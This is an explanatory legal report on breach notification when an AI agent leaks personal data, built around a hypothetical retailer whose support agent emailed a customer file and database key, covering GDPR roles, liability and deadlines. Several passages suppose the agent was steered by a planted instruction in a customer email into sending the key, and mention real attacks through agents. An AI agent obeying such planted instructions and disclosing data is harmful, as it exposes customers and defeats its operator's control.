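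Next, the company lists everything the key gave access to, based on the key's permissions rather than the agent's normal use of it. For example, a support agent may only look up one order at a time with a key that can export the whole table. If the key also allowed changes, the company has to consider altered and deleted records as well as copied ones. The company also lists any credentials stored in those systems and has to ask the same questions about each.

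The list should include people whose data was exposed during login attempts, as well as the owners of accounts that were entered. In another of the European regulators' worked examples, an attacker tried a simple password on a bank's website and got into about 2,000 accounts. A flaw in the site also revealed details of around 100,000 people. The bank told only the owners of the 2,000 accounts, but the regulators said it should have told everyone whose data was exposed.

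The third step is to check the access records for the whole time the key was exposed, from when it left the company until it stopped working. The start of that period is easy to find if the key was in an email, but if it was in an agent's memory or in published code, the exposure may have begun months before anyone noticed.

Agents make this check harder than usual. The retailer's agent kept answering emails all weekend with the same key, so the database recorded thousands of legitimate logins under the same name a thief would have used. The retailer has to compare those logins with the agent's trace and check where each connection came from. Clari/Salesloft gave Drift's partners a simple test. Drift connected only from a published list of internet addresses, so a successful login with a Drift token from any other address was suspect.

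Finally, the company decides whether it can rule out access. The EDPB draft form offers four settled answers for a breach of confidentiality:

- the data was taken or disclosed;
- it probably was, though there is no evidence;
- it was not, and there is reasonable evidence of that;
- the company cannot tell.

An empty log supports the third answer only if the log would have recorded an intruder. In one example, European regulators accepted such evidence from a small manufacturer hit by ransomware, which had logs of all data leaving its network and outside experts to read them. In a similar example, they warned that a sophisticated attacker can edit logs, so a missing entry proves little unless the company also sends copies to a separate server. When a company is unsure what an intruder did, they expect it to assume the worse case when assessing the risk. The company still has to weigh how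 sensitive the data is and who had the key to decide who must be told, but it can't treat its own lack of records as evidence of lower risk.

### Who else needs to know

The company that issued the key is often the most useful to call. Many service contracts require customers to report a lost key promptly, and the issuer may have records that the customer lacks. Cloudflare, for example, could see that the Drift thief had tried unsuccessfully to test one of its customers' tokens on 9 August.

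A supplier that holds tokens for its customers should tell them quickly about a leak, because customers have to revoke some of the tokens themselves. If the supplier is a processor and the incident is a personal data breach, the GDPR requires it to tell the controller without undue delay. If the tokens were lost but no personal data was affected, the duty to notify usually comes from the contract.

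Card schemes such as Visa and Mastercard have their own reporting rules, which bind shops through their contracts with banks. These rules generally apply as soon as a shop suspects that someone has accessed card data. A shop may therefore have to report a leaked key to a system that stores card numbers to its bank before it knows whether an outsider has used the key.

### The retailer's key

Suppose the retailer revokes its key at 10:00 on Monday, half an hour after someone reads the alert. By then the key has been exposed for 79 hours and 50 minutes. It gave access to a database of 200,000 customers, including the 12,000 in the file, so the retailer has to decide whether its notification duties also cover the other 188,000.

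In the first version, the database logged every query and sent a copy to a server that the key couldn't reach. Each query came from the vendor's platform and matches a step in the agent's trace. The retailer has reasonable evidence that nobody used the key, so it doesn't have to give notice for the 188,000, but it keeps an internal record of how it reached that view. It still has to notify the regulator about the file, and it would be sensible to mention the key in the same notice and explain why it has ruled out access.

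In the second version, the database keeps its access records for only 48 hours. The remaining records go back to 10:00 on Saturday and show nothing unusual, but the first 31 hours and 50 minutes, when the customer was most likely to open the email, are missing. If the database accepts connections only from the vendor's platform, the customer couldn't have used the key, and the missing records hardly matter. The cloud host's figures for outgoing data might show that nobody copied the whole table, but they wouldn't reveal the theft of a few records.

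If none of this helps, the retailer should answer on the draft form that it cannot tell, and say in its notice that up to 200,000 people may be affected. It could argue that it has no duty to do so, since it has no evidence that anyone used the key. But it is already reporting the file, so adding the key takes little extra work, and leaving it out would look bad if the records later turned up for sale.

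Whether to warn all 200,000 customers is harder to decide, because Article 34 requires a warning only when a high risk to them is likely. A customer who asked about an order and was accidentally sent a database key probably didn't try it. If the trace shows that the customer's message contained a planted instruction, the retailer should assume that the sender wanted the key and used it. Warning everyone would then be safer, particularly if the database held passwords that customers might use elsewhere. In California, a gap in the records is weak grounds for believing that someone acquired listed data, but a planted instruction would make that belief much more reasonable.

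## Which organisation has to notify

At least three companies were involved in the retailer's leak. The retailer deployed the agent, the vendor ran it on its platform, and the model firm's software selected the attachment. No employee at any of them decided to send it. Under the GDPR, the retailer must notify the regulator because it is the controller. The vendor and the model firm must each report what they know to the company that hired them. Most business agents fit this pattern, as long as each supplier uses the data only for its customer.

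### Who is responsible when no employee acted

A company is a controller under Article 4(7) of the GDPR if it chooses the purposes and means of processing. It makes that choice before the software runs, and nobody has to approve each operation afterwards. The AEPD's guidance on agents, *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026), treats an agent as one of the means a controller can choose. A law firm's commentary, Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, describes this as a split between execution and responsibility. The agent may carry out the processing, but the law attributes it to the controller or processor that deploys the agent.

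The AEPD also explains how to trace an entry in an agent's log back to people. If the log shows that the agent opened a customer's record, the cause may be the system's design, which the controller influenced at least by choosing that system. It may also be the configuration, such as standing instructions or scheduled tasks, or a user's prompt, which can trigger many operations at once. In a business, all of these causes normally trace back to the organisation, because its own staff set up the agent and give it work.

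In its January 2026 report on agents, the ICO accepts that developers and deployers don't fully control how an agent behaves, but points out that they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. These decisions seem the better basis for the duty to notify, since nobody at the retailer could have predicted that email.

Other authorities have said less. The EDPB does not appear to have published guidelines on agents. Its nearest text is *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft about collecting training data, which calls for a case-by-case analysis of each organisation's role. In France, the data protection authority (CNIL) and an advisory council on AI and digital policy (CIANum) warned in a joint note that agentic systems strain the GDPR's basic principles and weaken users' control over where their data goes (CIANum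 and CNIL, 2026). Norton Rose Fulbright's *The French national data protection authority and the AI and digital council* describes the CNIL's reflections as preliminary and adds that regulation was written without this case in mind.

Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, suggests that the problem may be fundamental, because data protection law relies on assumptions about consent, limited purposes and which data is personal, and agents that pursue open-ended goals challenge all of them. This matters less for breach notification, because a regulator can usually tell who deployed an agent even if the agent's purpose was vague. It matters more when an agent signs up to new services by itself. The AEPD warns that an agent could give consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf, and a company may then have a supplier it doesn't know about.

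US regulators also start from existing law. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that AI is not exempt from it. State breach statutes assign the duty to notify according to who owns or holds the data, regardless of what software handled it.

### The supply chain under the GDPR

Article 33(2) requires the processor to tell the controller about a breach. The processor doesn't assess the risk to people first, because that is the controller's job. Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor acts only on the controller's documented instructions and helps the controller meet its breach duties. A processor needs the controller's authorisation to bring in another processor (a sub-processor). It must impose the same data protection obligations on the sub-processor, and it remains fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them.

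Under Article 28(10), a processor that starts to decide the purposes and means of processing itself counts as a controller for that processing. It must then assess the risk of any breach and notify the regulator itself. One supplier can therefore be a processor for some uses of the data and a controller for others. Both roles can exist inside one corporate group. After a 2023 cyberattack on the outsourcing group Capita, the UK regulator fined the parent company £8 million as a controller and its pensions subsidiary £6 million as a processor.

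The retailer should plan on notifying, though it could argue that the vendor became a controller when its agent did something the retailer never asked for. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held, in a case about a Lithuanian health app, that a controller can be fined for what its processor does on its behalf, unless the controller cannot reasonably be taken to have agreed to the processing. The retailer could rely on that exception because it didn't agree to email out its customer file. But Article 33(2) is based on the assumption that a processor can suffer a breach and still be a processor, and it would rarely apply if every unwanted disclosure turned the vendor into the controller.

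#### The deployer

The deployer is usually the controller, but it can be a processor. If the retailer had hired a call centre that used an agent to answer the emails, the call centre would be both the deployer and a processor. It would report a leak to the retailer, just as it would if one of its staff had sent the file.

The AEPD expects the controller to document how data flows through the agent, naming each outside party and its role. After a leak, the controller can also use that document to see which suppliers to call.

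#### The agent platform

The retailer's vendor is a processor, so it reports breaches to the retailer. It becomes a controller if it uses the data for its own purposes, for instance by training a general support product on the retailer's emails. The AEPD accepts that such further use may be lawful, but expects the original controller to check the contract and the terms of service for it.

If the vendor's training copy later leaks, the vendor has to notify the regulator. The retailer may also have to notify if it never authorised the vendor to keep a copy, because its customers' data has then gone somewhere it shouldn't have.

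#### The model provider

A model provider that the vendor hired is a sub-processor and normally reports to the vendor, which tells the retailer. If the retailer uses its own account with a model provider, as some platforms allow, the provider works directly for the retailer and has to report to it. When one processor sends data to another under the EU's standard clauses for sending data abroad, the recipient has to tell the sender about a breach and, where appropriate and feasible, also tell the controller directly.

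A model provider often has nothing to report, because it returns text and never learns that the text was emailed to the wrong person. The first Spanish notification of an attack through an agent came from the affected organisation. The AEPD, which received it, cautioned that the use of a particular model did not mean that anyone had compromised the model or its provider's systems.

Training is the most obvious way for a provider to become a controller. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), which Ireland's Data Protection Commission issued on 4 December, says that several global technology companies had planned to train models on private messages reached through agents. The regulator told them that this would not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. The statement concerns training and does not assign controller or processor roles, but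 a company that trains its own models on other people's messages is pursuing its own purpose. If the training data leaked, the company itself would have to notify the regulator.

#### Connected tools

An agent may call dozens of outside services in a week, and the AEPD sorts them by what they receive and why:

- A service that supplies opening hours or share prices, and can't link the request to a user, has no role in data protection law.
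- A translation or storage service that receives personal data for the controller's task is a processor. If it receives no personal data but keeps a history linked to the user so that it can provide the service, it is a processor for that history.
- A public register from which the agent retrieves someone's details is normally a separate controller.
- An insurer that receives treatment costs from a clinic's agent is also a separate controller, as it would be if a clerk had sent them.

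A car hire firm under contract to a company is a processor when the company's agent fetches an employee's billing details from it. (Readers of the English edition, the AEPD's *Agentic artificial intelligence*, will find the opposite answer there, but it is a translation error.)

The distinction matters after a leak because, under Article 33(2), only a processor has to notify a controller. If the insurer leaks the treatment cost data, it must assess and notify its own breach, but the GDPR doesn't require it to warn the clinic.

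### The same roles elsewhere

The UK GDPR divides the duties in the same way. In California, a business that owns or licenses the data must notify residents, and a business that maintains it for them must tell the owner or licensee immediately after discovering the breach. Under HIPAA, a contractor must tell the healthcare organisation within 60 days. In Singapore, a data intermediary must tell the organisation it works for, which decides whether to notify the PDPC.

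Australia's scheme doesn't distinguish between controllers and processors. If several organisations hold the same data, each is responsible for notifying, but a notice from one fulfils the duty for all. The regulator suggests that the organisation with the closest relationship to the affected people should send it. If nobody notifies because each organisation assumes another will, all of them may break the law.

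### Agents outside the usual chain

#### An employee's unapproved agent

If a retailer's employee connects a work mailbox to a personal AI account and the agent sends customer details to a stranger, the retailer is still the controller. The EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors presume that employees who process data in the course of an organisation's activities do so under its control. An employee who takes the data for private purposes, such as setting up a rival shop, becomes a controller for that use.

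The AEPD addressed this situation in an October 2026 guide for users. According to *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026), the guide tells employees to use only assistants their organisation has authorised and not to connect work email to personal AI accounts. Client data remains the organisation's responsibility.

In practice, the retailer may have difficulty finding out about the leak. The provider of the personal account has no contract with the retailer and may not know that it exists, so a warning would go to the employee. The ICO points out that oversight is harder when staff create agents for one task and delete them soon afterwards. Deleting the agent may also delete evidence of the leak. A company that bans unapproved agents without giving staff an easy way to admit to using one will probably hear about such leaks late.

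#### A consumer's personal agent

The GDPR doesn't apply to people who process data for purely personal or household activities. Someone whose agent forwards a friend's medical news to the wrong relative therefore has no duty to notify a regulator. The exemption is narrow, and the EU's Court of Justice has refused it to a woman who published details of fellow volunteers on a website and to a man whose home camera filmed the street. A sole trader whose agent handles customers' emails would not qualify either.

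The household exemption does not cover the company that supplies the agent. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. If the supplier profiles users or trains on their data for its own purposes, it is a controller and has to notify when that data leaks. If it only follows the user's instructions, it looks like a processor whose controller is not covered by the GDPR. The supplier can then warn the user, who has no duty to warn anyone else.

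That leaves out the people who wrote to the user. The Irish regulator notes that they probably don't know an agent can read their messages. In its October guide, *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, the AEPD reminds users that authorising an agent doesn't give them free use of other people's information, and that they may be responsible for actions they have allowed it to take. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't create a notification duty where the exemption applies.

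If a customer's personal agent logs in to a retailer's site with the customer's permission and then leaks the customer's order history, the retailer probably has no breach to report, because it gave the data to an agent the customer had authorised. It probably does have one if the agent accessed other customers' orders.

#### Agents of two firms

Suppose the retailer's agent exchanges messages about late parcels with a delivery company's agent. The delivery company generally decides how to run its own network, so it is usually a separate controller for the addresses it receives. If the delivery company leaks those addresses, it has to notify. If the retailer's agent sends the delivery company more data than it needs, the retailer has to assess that disclosure.

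The two companies may instead be joint controllers, if they decide together why and how to use some of the data. This could be the case if, for example, they share a system that scores customers for delivery risk. Article 26 then requires an arrangement that sets out each company's responsibilities, and the EDPB recommends that the arrangement name the company that will lead on breach notification.

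Live negotiation between agents makes it harder to tell which organisation has to notify. One agent may offer extra data to get a quicker answer, and the other may store it for later. The ICO expects differing approaches to security and transparency to increase the risk of breaches when many agents interact, but it doesn't say which firm should notify. It is safest for each firm to assess the part of the incident it can see, because a duplicate notice does much less harm than a missing one.

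### What contracts add

The GDPR does not set a number of hours for a processor to notify "without undue delay", so the EDPB recommends that the contract set a specific period and name a contact. These periods add up along a chain. If the model firm has 48 hours to tell the vendor, and the vendor has 48 hours to tell the retailer, four days can pass before the retailer learns of the breach. In the Drift theft, Cloudflare notified its own customers 16 days after the attacker copied its support cases.

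Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS) all host AI models. In their standard data protection terms, they commit to notifying customers without undue delay, but don't set a deadline in hours. Microsoft and Google Cloud also commit to notifying customers promptly. All three companies add that a notice is not an admission of fault.

The terms differ more in what they cover. Google's cover a breach of Google's own security that affects data on systems it manages or controls, and AWS's also refer to a breach of its own security. Microsoft's cover a breach of security that affects data while Microsoft processes it, but don't specify whose security must have failed. If an agent uses a valid login to email out a file, Google or AWS could argue that its own security worked and that the clause doesn't apply. Microsoft's wording gives a customer more room to dispute that argument. The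 terms don't narrow Article 33(2), so a processor that knows of a personal data breach must still report it.

AWS may send its notice to the customer's account administrators by any means it chooses, so an out-of-date contact address can delay it by days. Google does not commit to examining the customer's data to see which laws apply to it. Microsoft requires customers to report possible misuse of their accounts or credentials promptly, so a retailer that leaks a key may have to notify its supplier too. Providers revise these terms, and large customers can sometimes negotiate better ones.

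The contract needs a separate clause on access to the trace. Article 28 requires the processor to help with breaches, but it takes into account the information the processor has, and a vendor that has already deleted the trace can't help much. A useful clause specifies which records the vendor keeps (prompts, retrieved documents, calls to other services), for how long, and how soon it will hand them over. It also requires the vendor to obtain the same promises from the firm that supplies the model. Hennis lists an activity history and a way to stop the agent immediately among the features the AEPD expects of providers, and argues that a company whose vendor can't show them is buying a system it cannot supervise.

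A contract may also authorise the vendor to file the notice with the regulator. The EDPB accepts this arrangement, which could help a small shop with no privacy staff, but the controller remains legally responsible for the notice.

### Who pays for the loss

The duty to notify doesn't depend on fault, so a company may have to notify a breach even if it owes nobody compensation. A supplier may have to pay compensation even if it never contacts a regulator.

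Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can claim compensation for damage that an infringement causes. A controller is liable for processing that infringes the regulation. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can avoid liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible. If both are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover full compensation from one of them, which can then claim a share back from the other.

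In a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller can't escape liability merely by showing that someone acting under its authority ignored instructions. Blaming software probably wouldn't work either. But in a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the court held that unauthorised disclosure by outsiders is not enough to show that security was inadequate, although the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. The court also accepted that a well-founded fear that personal data will be misused can count as damage.

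Courts have also rejected companies' attempts to disown their automated statements. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The British Columbia tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected the argument, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The case is a limited guide because the small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts and the dispute concerned bad advice, not leaked data.

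Another possible route is vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. No reported decision appears to have settled whether it applies to AI agents. The first obstacle is that software isn't a person, so it can't commit a wrong for which its owner could be liable.

Even if a court got past that, it would have to decide when an agent is still doing its job. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. A company whose agent followed a planted instruction might argue that the agent had likewise stopped working for it. The comparison is weak, because the agent has no vendetta and the company both gave it access to the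 data and exposed it to strangers' emails. Claimants will usually do better to sue the company for its own poor security, which avoids the question.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that they took reasonable care.

### The retailer's chain

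Assume that the retailer is established in Spain and hired its own email service, and that every supplier used the data only on instructions.

| Company | Role under the GDPR | Whom it has to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Controller | The AEPD and the ICO; the 900 Californians with licence numbers and California's Attorney General; other customers if the risk to them is high |
| Vendor | Processor | The retailer |
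| Model firm | Sub-processor | The vendor, if it becomes aware of the breach |
| Email service | Processor | The retailer, if it becomes aware of the breach |

The customer who received the file is a private individual and doesn't have to notify anyone.

A retailer based in California with no EU establishment would notify the AEPD as well, because its EU customers all live in Spain. If they lived in five EU countries, it would have to notify five regulators. The EDPB's guidelines allow only companies established in the EU to deal with a single lead regulator.

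If the vendor's own monitoring flagged the email early on Friday and the vendor told nobody until Monday, the vendor has very likely broken Article 33(2), and the retailer could claim compensation if the contract allows it. The retailer must still send its own notices. Whether the retailer's 72 hours started when the vendor became aware is a separate question.

The retailer may also face claims from customers. If it is large enough to fall under California's consumer privacy act, the 900 Californians can seek between $107 and $799 each, or $96,300 to $719,100 in total, without proving any loss, provided the leak resulted from a failure to maintain reasonable security. The retailer could try to recover the money from the vendor, but suppliers often cap their liability at a year's fees. If the retailer pays $40,000 a year for the agent, such a cap would leave it paying $56,300 even at the bottom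 of that range.

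## When the clock starts and how long it runs

Under the GDPR, a controller has 72 hours to notify the regulator, counted from when it becomes aware of the breach rather than from when the breach happened. A company that discovers a year-old leak today can still report it on time.

### What awareness means

Article 33 doesn't define "aware". In its guidelines, the EDPB treats a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A company that sees signs of an intruder on its network becomes aware only when it checks its systems and confirms that the intruder reached personal data. If someone reports receiving a customer's details and encloses them, the company is aware straight away.

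The EDPB allows a short investigation between the first warning and reasonable certainty, and the 72 hours don't run while it lasts. The guidelines set no maximum in hours, but the EDPB expects the company to start as soon as possible and, except in unusual cases, to have an answer soon after the first alert. The investigation only has to establish whether a breach has occurred. The company assesses the risk to people afterwards, within the 72 hours. *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines*, a commentary by the law firm Wyrick Robbins, warns that companies probably can't gain time by investigating, because the EDPB says that a notice need not wait for a full risk assessment.

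When an agent has emailed a file to the wrong person, an employee of the retailer only has to open the sent message and look at the attachment to establish whether there was a breach. Finding out whether anyone used the database key may take weeks, but the answer affects only the size of the breach. Establishing whether there was a breach can reasonably take longer if the agent passed data to an outside service during a task, since somebody first has to reconstruct what the request contained.

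The GDPR's recitals also refer to measures that establish "immediately" whether a breach has taken place, and the EDPB concludes that a controller must make sure it learns of breaches in good time. The EDPB counts the ability to detect a breach as part of the general duty of security in Article 32. It adds that if a company doesn't act promptly on a first alert and it turns out that there was a breach, the company may be treated as having failed to notify. Ignoring alerts therefore doesn't usefully extend the deadline.

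### Whether a company knows what its software has recorded

The retailer's trace recorded the email at 02:10 on Friday, and the monitoring program flagged it at 02:14. If the retailer became aware of the breach at either time, its 72 hours ran out on Monday morning, before anyone had read the alert. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether a log entry or an automated alert can make a company aware of a breach before a person reads it.

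The trace alone is a weak basis for finding that the company was aware of the breach. Most business software keeps logs, so if recording an event counted as knowing about it, companies would be aware of nearly every breach as soon as it happened, and the EDPB's investigation period would serve no purpose. The entry also records only that the agent attached a file, which it may do hundreds of times a day, with nothing to mark this attachment as a mistake.

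#### The case against counting an unread alert

An alert is closer to a report, because a program has already flagged the event as suspicious. But the EDPB's wording suggests that an alert alone is not awareness. Its guidelines describe the initial alert as the point when the controller or processor suspects an incident, and they allow a company to investigate after detecting one itself. If an alert starts only the investigation even when somebody has read it, an unread alert is unlikely to start the deadline.

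Monitoring programs also raise many false alarms. Reasonable certainty means having judged that this particular alarm is real, and nobody at the retailer had done that by Saturday.

There is some authority that software doesn't know things in the legal sense. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) was a dispute about cryptocurrency trades between two computer programs. To decide what one side knew when the contracts were made, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at the programmer's knowledge and not at anything in the program. The case concerned contract law and software that always gave the same output for the same input, so it is only a limited guide to an AI agent's alerts.

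#### The case for counting it

The opposing argument starts from the retailer's choice to have a program keep watch. If a night guard had seen the email go out and logged it, the retailer would struggle to claim that it knew nothing until the manager read the log on Monday. Replacing the guard with software shouldn't give the retailer extra time. If awareness always required a human reader, a company could postpone its deadline by employing fewer people to read alerts, and the delay would harm its customers.

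Two decisions about human failures support this argument. In December 2018 Twitter's US parent company learned of a bug that had made some users' private tweets public. Its lawyers recognised a possible data breach on 3 January 2019, but staff skipped the step of notifying the data protection officer. Twitter's Irish subsidiary, which was the controller, learned of the breach on 7 January and notified the Irish regulator the next day. The regulator held that the subsidiary should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, and fined it €450,000.

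Booking.com made a similar argument in the Netherlands. A hotel told the company in January 2019 that someone had obtained guests' details. Booking.com said it became aware of the breach in early February, after its security team had investigated, and it notified the Dutch regulator on 7 February. The regulator counted from 13 January, found the notice 22 days late and fined the company €475,000.

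In both cases someone in the business had the information, whereas nobody at the retailer did. But neither regulator let a failure of internal reporting postpone the deadline, and an alert sent to an empty office looks much like such a failure.

The current wording probably means that an unread alert doesn't make a company aware of a breach, but that the company has to answer separately for leaving it unread. US securities law offers an example. In 2024 R.R. Donnelley, a printing and communications company, paid about $2.1 million to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case. Its intrusion detection system had raised alerts for weeks in late 2021, and the company had not reviewed them properly. The SEC didn't have to decide when the company knew of the attack, because it could object to how the company handled alerts.

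#### When the argument for awareness is stronger

Some companies let a security agent sort alerts, revoke keys and close cases with no human review. If that agent classifies the email as a breach and revokes the key on Friday night, the company would struggle to argue that it had not yet concluded there was a breach, because it had already acted on that conclusion.

The retailer's position would also change if the customer who received the file wrote back on Saturday to say so and the support agent answered with an apology. The EDPB regards a company as aware when an outsider tells it about a disclosure and supplies the evidence. The retailer chose the agent as its contact point for customers, so a regulator is unlikely to accept that nobody had told the retailer. Companies that use support agents would be wise to send such messages straight to a person.

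The agent might notice the error and write in its trace that it attached the wrong file. An employee who realised this would normally be expected to tell a manager, and the company could be held responsible if they didn't. It is also unsettled whether the company would be treated the same way if the agent only recorded the error in its trace.

HIPAA treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. A hospital that receives an alert on Friday but doesn't read it until Monday should therefore count from Friday. HIPAA also treats the organisation as knowing whatever its staff and legal agents know, except for the person who committed the breach. Even if an AI agent could be a legal agent, that exception would seem to apply when the agent itself leaked the data.

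#### When the supplier knows first

If the alert went to the vendor and not to the retailer, the EDPB generally considers the retailer, as controller, to be aware once the vendor, as its processor, informs it. A 2017 draft of the guidelines was stricter and treated the controller as aware as soon as the processor was. The Twitter decision limits the benefit of this change, because the US parent was the Irish subsidiary's processor and its delay still counted against the subsidiary. A regulator might be more lenient with a small retailer and an independent vendor, but the retailer would have to show that it had arranged to hear about breaches quickly.

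A company may also learn from the victim what its own agent did. OpenAI said it learned what its agents had done in the July 2026 intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to HSF Kramer. No authority is known to have tested whether OpenAI should have found out sooner from its own records.

### The current deadlines

Laws other than the GDPR also set deadlines, and they don't all count from the same event. The table lists the main ones. AI-specific laws have separate deadlines, covered later.

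| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | The controller becomes aware of a notifiable breach | 72 hours where feasible; for people at high risk, without undue delay | Data protection regulator; people affected |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification | National cyber response team or authority |
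| DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms | The firm classifies an incident as major | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours after awareness; intermediate report 72 hours after the first notice; final report a month after the intermediate one | Financial supervisor |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A manufacturer becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available (flaw) or a month after the notification (incident) | National cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
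| HIPAA | The organisation knows of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence | Without unreasonable delay and within 60 days; for fewer than 500 people, the department can be told within 60 days of the end of the year | Patients; Department of Health and Human Services; the media if the breach affects more than 500 people in a state |
| California breach statute | The business discovers the breach or receives notice of it | 30 days for residents; for more than 500 residents, a sample notice 15 days after that | Residents; Attorney General |
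| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (2023 rule) | A listed company decides that an incident is material | Four business days | Investors, through a public filing |
| CIRCIA, the US law on critical infrastructure | The organisation reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Australia | The organisation has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, then reasonable grounds to believe there was one | 30 days to assess the suspicion, then notice as soon as practicable | Information Commissioner; people at risk |
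| Singapore | The organisation assesses the breach as notifiable | Three calendar days for the regulator; as soon as practicable for people who face significant harm | PDPC; people affected |

Several of these laws cover only certain organisations. NIS2 applies to listed sectors, so it usually doesn't cover a shop that sells its own goods online, but it may cover the cloud company that runs the shop's agent. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and apply to those who make digital products for the EU market. An agent that customers install on their own machines can be such a product, but one that the vendor offers purely as a web service usually isn't.

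CIRCIA's deadlines do not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in 2024 and later moved its target for the final rule to May 2026, so a company in a critical sector should check whether the duty already applies to it. In the UK, HSF Kramer expected the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to expand duties comparable to those in NIS2.

The SEC and Singapore deadlines start with the organisation's own decision, so an organisation could be tempted to delay it. The SEC therefore requires companies to decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, and Singapore's regulator generally expects an assessment within 30 days. Delay wasn't an issue in the Bee Cheng Hiang case, because the company notified two days after the faulty mailing.

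A bank whose agent leaks customer records could face the shortest deadline in the table. If it classifies the incident as major at noon, it must notify its supervisor by 16:00, long before the data protection notice is due. HSF Kramer advises organisations to assume several deadlines are running at once. A sensible response plan starts with the report that has the shortest applicable deadline, because its facts will also form the core of the others.

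### The retailer's two possible deadlines

If the retailer was aware when the alert fired at 02:14 on Friday, its 72 hours ended at 02:14 on Monday, and the notice was already 7 hours and 16 minutes late when an employee read the alert at 09:30 that day. If the retailer became aware only when the employee read the alert, it has until 09:30 on Thursday. A brief check of the sent message might push back the second deadline by a few minutes, but not by a day.

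An EU regulation on counting time periods, to which the EDPB refers, excludes the hour in which the event happened, so on a strict count the deadlines fall at 03:00 on Monday or 10:00 on Thursday. The regulation counts weekends but requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days. This requirement arguably applies to the 72 hours. If so, a period that began early on Friday would run at least until the end of Monday, which would give the retailer 14 and a half hours after reading the alert. Relying on this argument would be risky, but it is worth mentioning to a regulator that counts from Friday.

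The retailer doesn't have to settle the question before it notifies. Article 33(4) allows a controller to provide information in phases when it can't provide everything at once, and the EDPB says that missing details, such as the exact number of people affected, shouldn't delay the first notice. The retailer could therefore send a short notice by 18:00 on Monday, 63 and a half hours before the later deadline and less than 16 hours after the earlier one. If it waited until Thursday morning and the regulator rejected its argument about awareness, the notice would be more than three days late.

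The first notice should give both times, 02:14 on Friday for the alert and 09:30 on Monday for the first reading, and explain why nobody read it sooner. A late notice must include reasons for the delay, so this explanation meets that requirement if the regulator counts from the earlier time. The EDPB also recommends saying that more information will follow. If the trace later shows that the file never left the company's mail server, the retailer can update the notice and record that the event was not a breach.

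Notifying the regulator in phases doesn't postpone the warning to customers. Where Article 34 requires a warning, the company must give it without undue delay, and the EDPB says that in exceptional cases it may have to come before the notice to the regulator. The 900 people whose driving licence numbers were in the file shouldn't have to wait for a complete analysis of the database logs.

An agent may also repeat its mistake. If the retailer's agent had sent similar files to 40 customers over the weekend, each email would, strictly speaking, be a separate breach. The EDPB accepts a single "bundled" notice when the same type of data leaked in the same way over a fairly short time. It wouldn't accept a bundled notice for an agent that emailed order histories on Friday and deleted delivery addresses on Sunday.

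In California, it hardly matters whether the 30 days start on Friday or Monday. The deadline moves only from a Sunday to the following Wednesday, and the retailer should be able to write to 900 people well before either.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, which is not yet law, would raise the notification threshold and change how breaches are reported. It would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and introduce a common EU template, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Companies would file their notices through a single EU portal, which ENISA would have to pilot and test first, according to LexBlog (2025).

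The new threshold would also reverse the rule for companies that can't assess the risk. At present, they have to notify. The proposed wording, which LexBlog quotes, would require notification only if a high risk is likely, so they would no longer have to.

The member states have accepted some of the Commission's proposal. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft of 21 May 2026, kept the higher threshold but restored the 72-hour deadline. It replaced the EU portal with an entry point in each country, which would open within 30 months of the law taking effect instead of the Commission's 18. The EDPB would also have to list circumstances in which a high risk is or isn't likely. Companies would still have to document every breach.

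The Council of the EU's position, announced in October, keeps the national entry points and adds an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White describes the portals the same way in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Neither article mentions a deadline in hours, so the May draft is the best available evidence that governments want to keep the 72-hour deadline, though they may have changed the deadline since.

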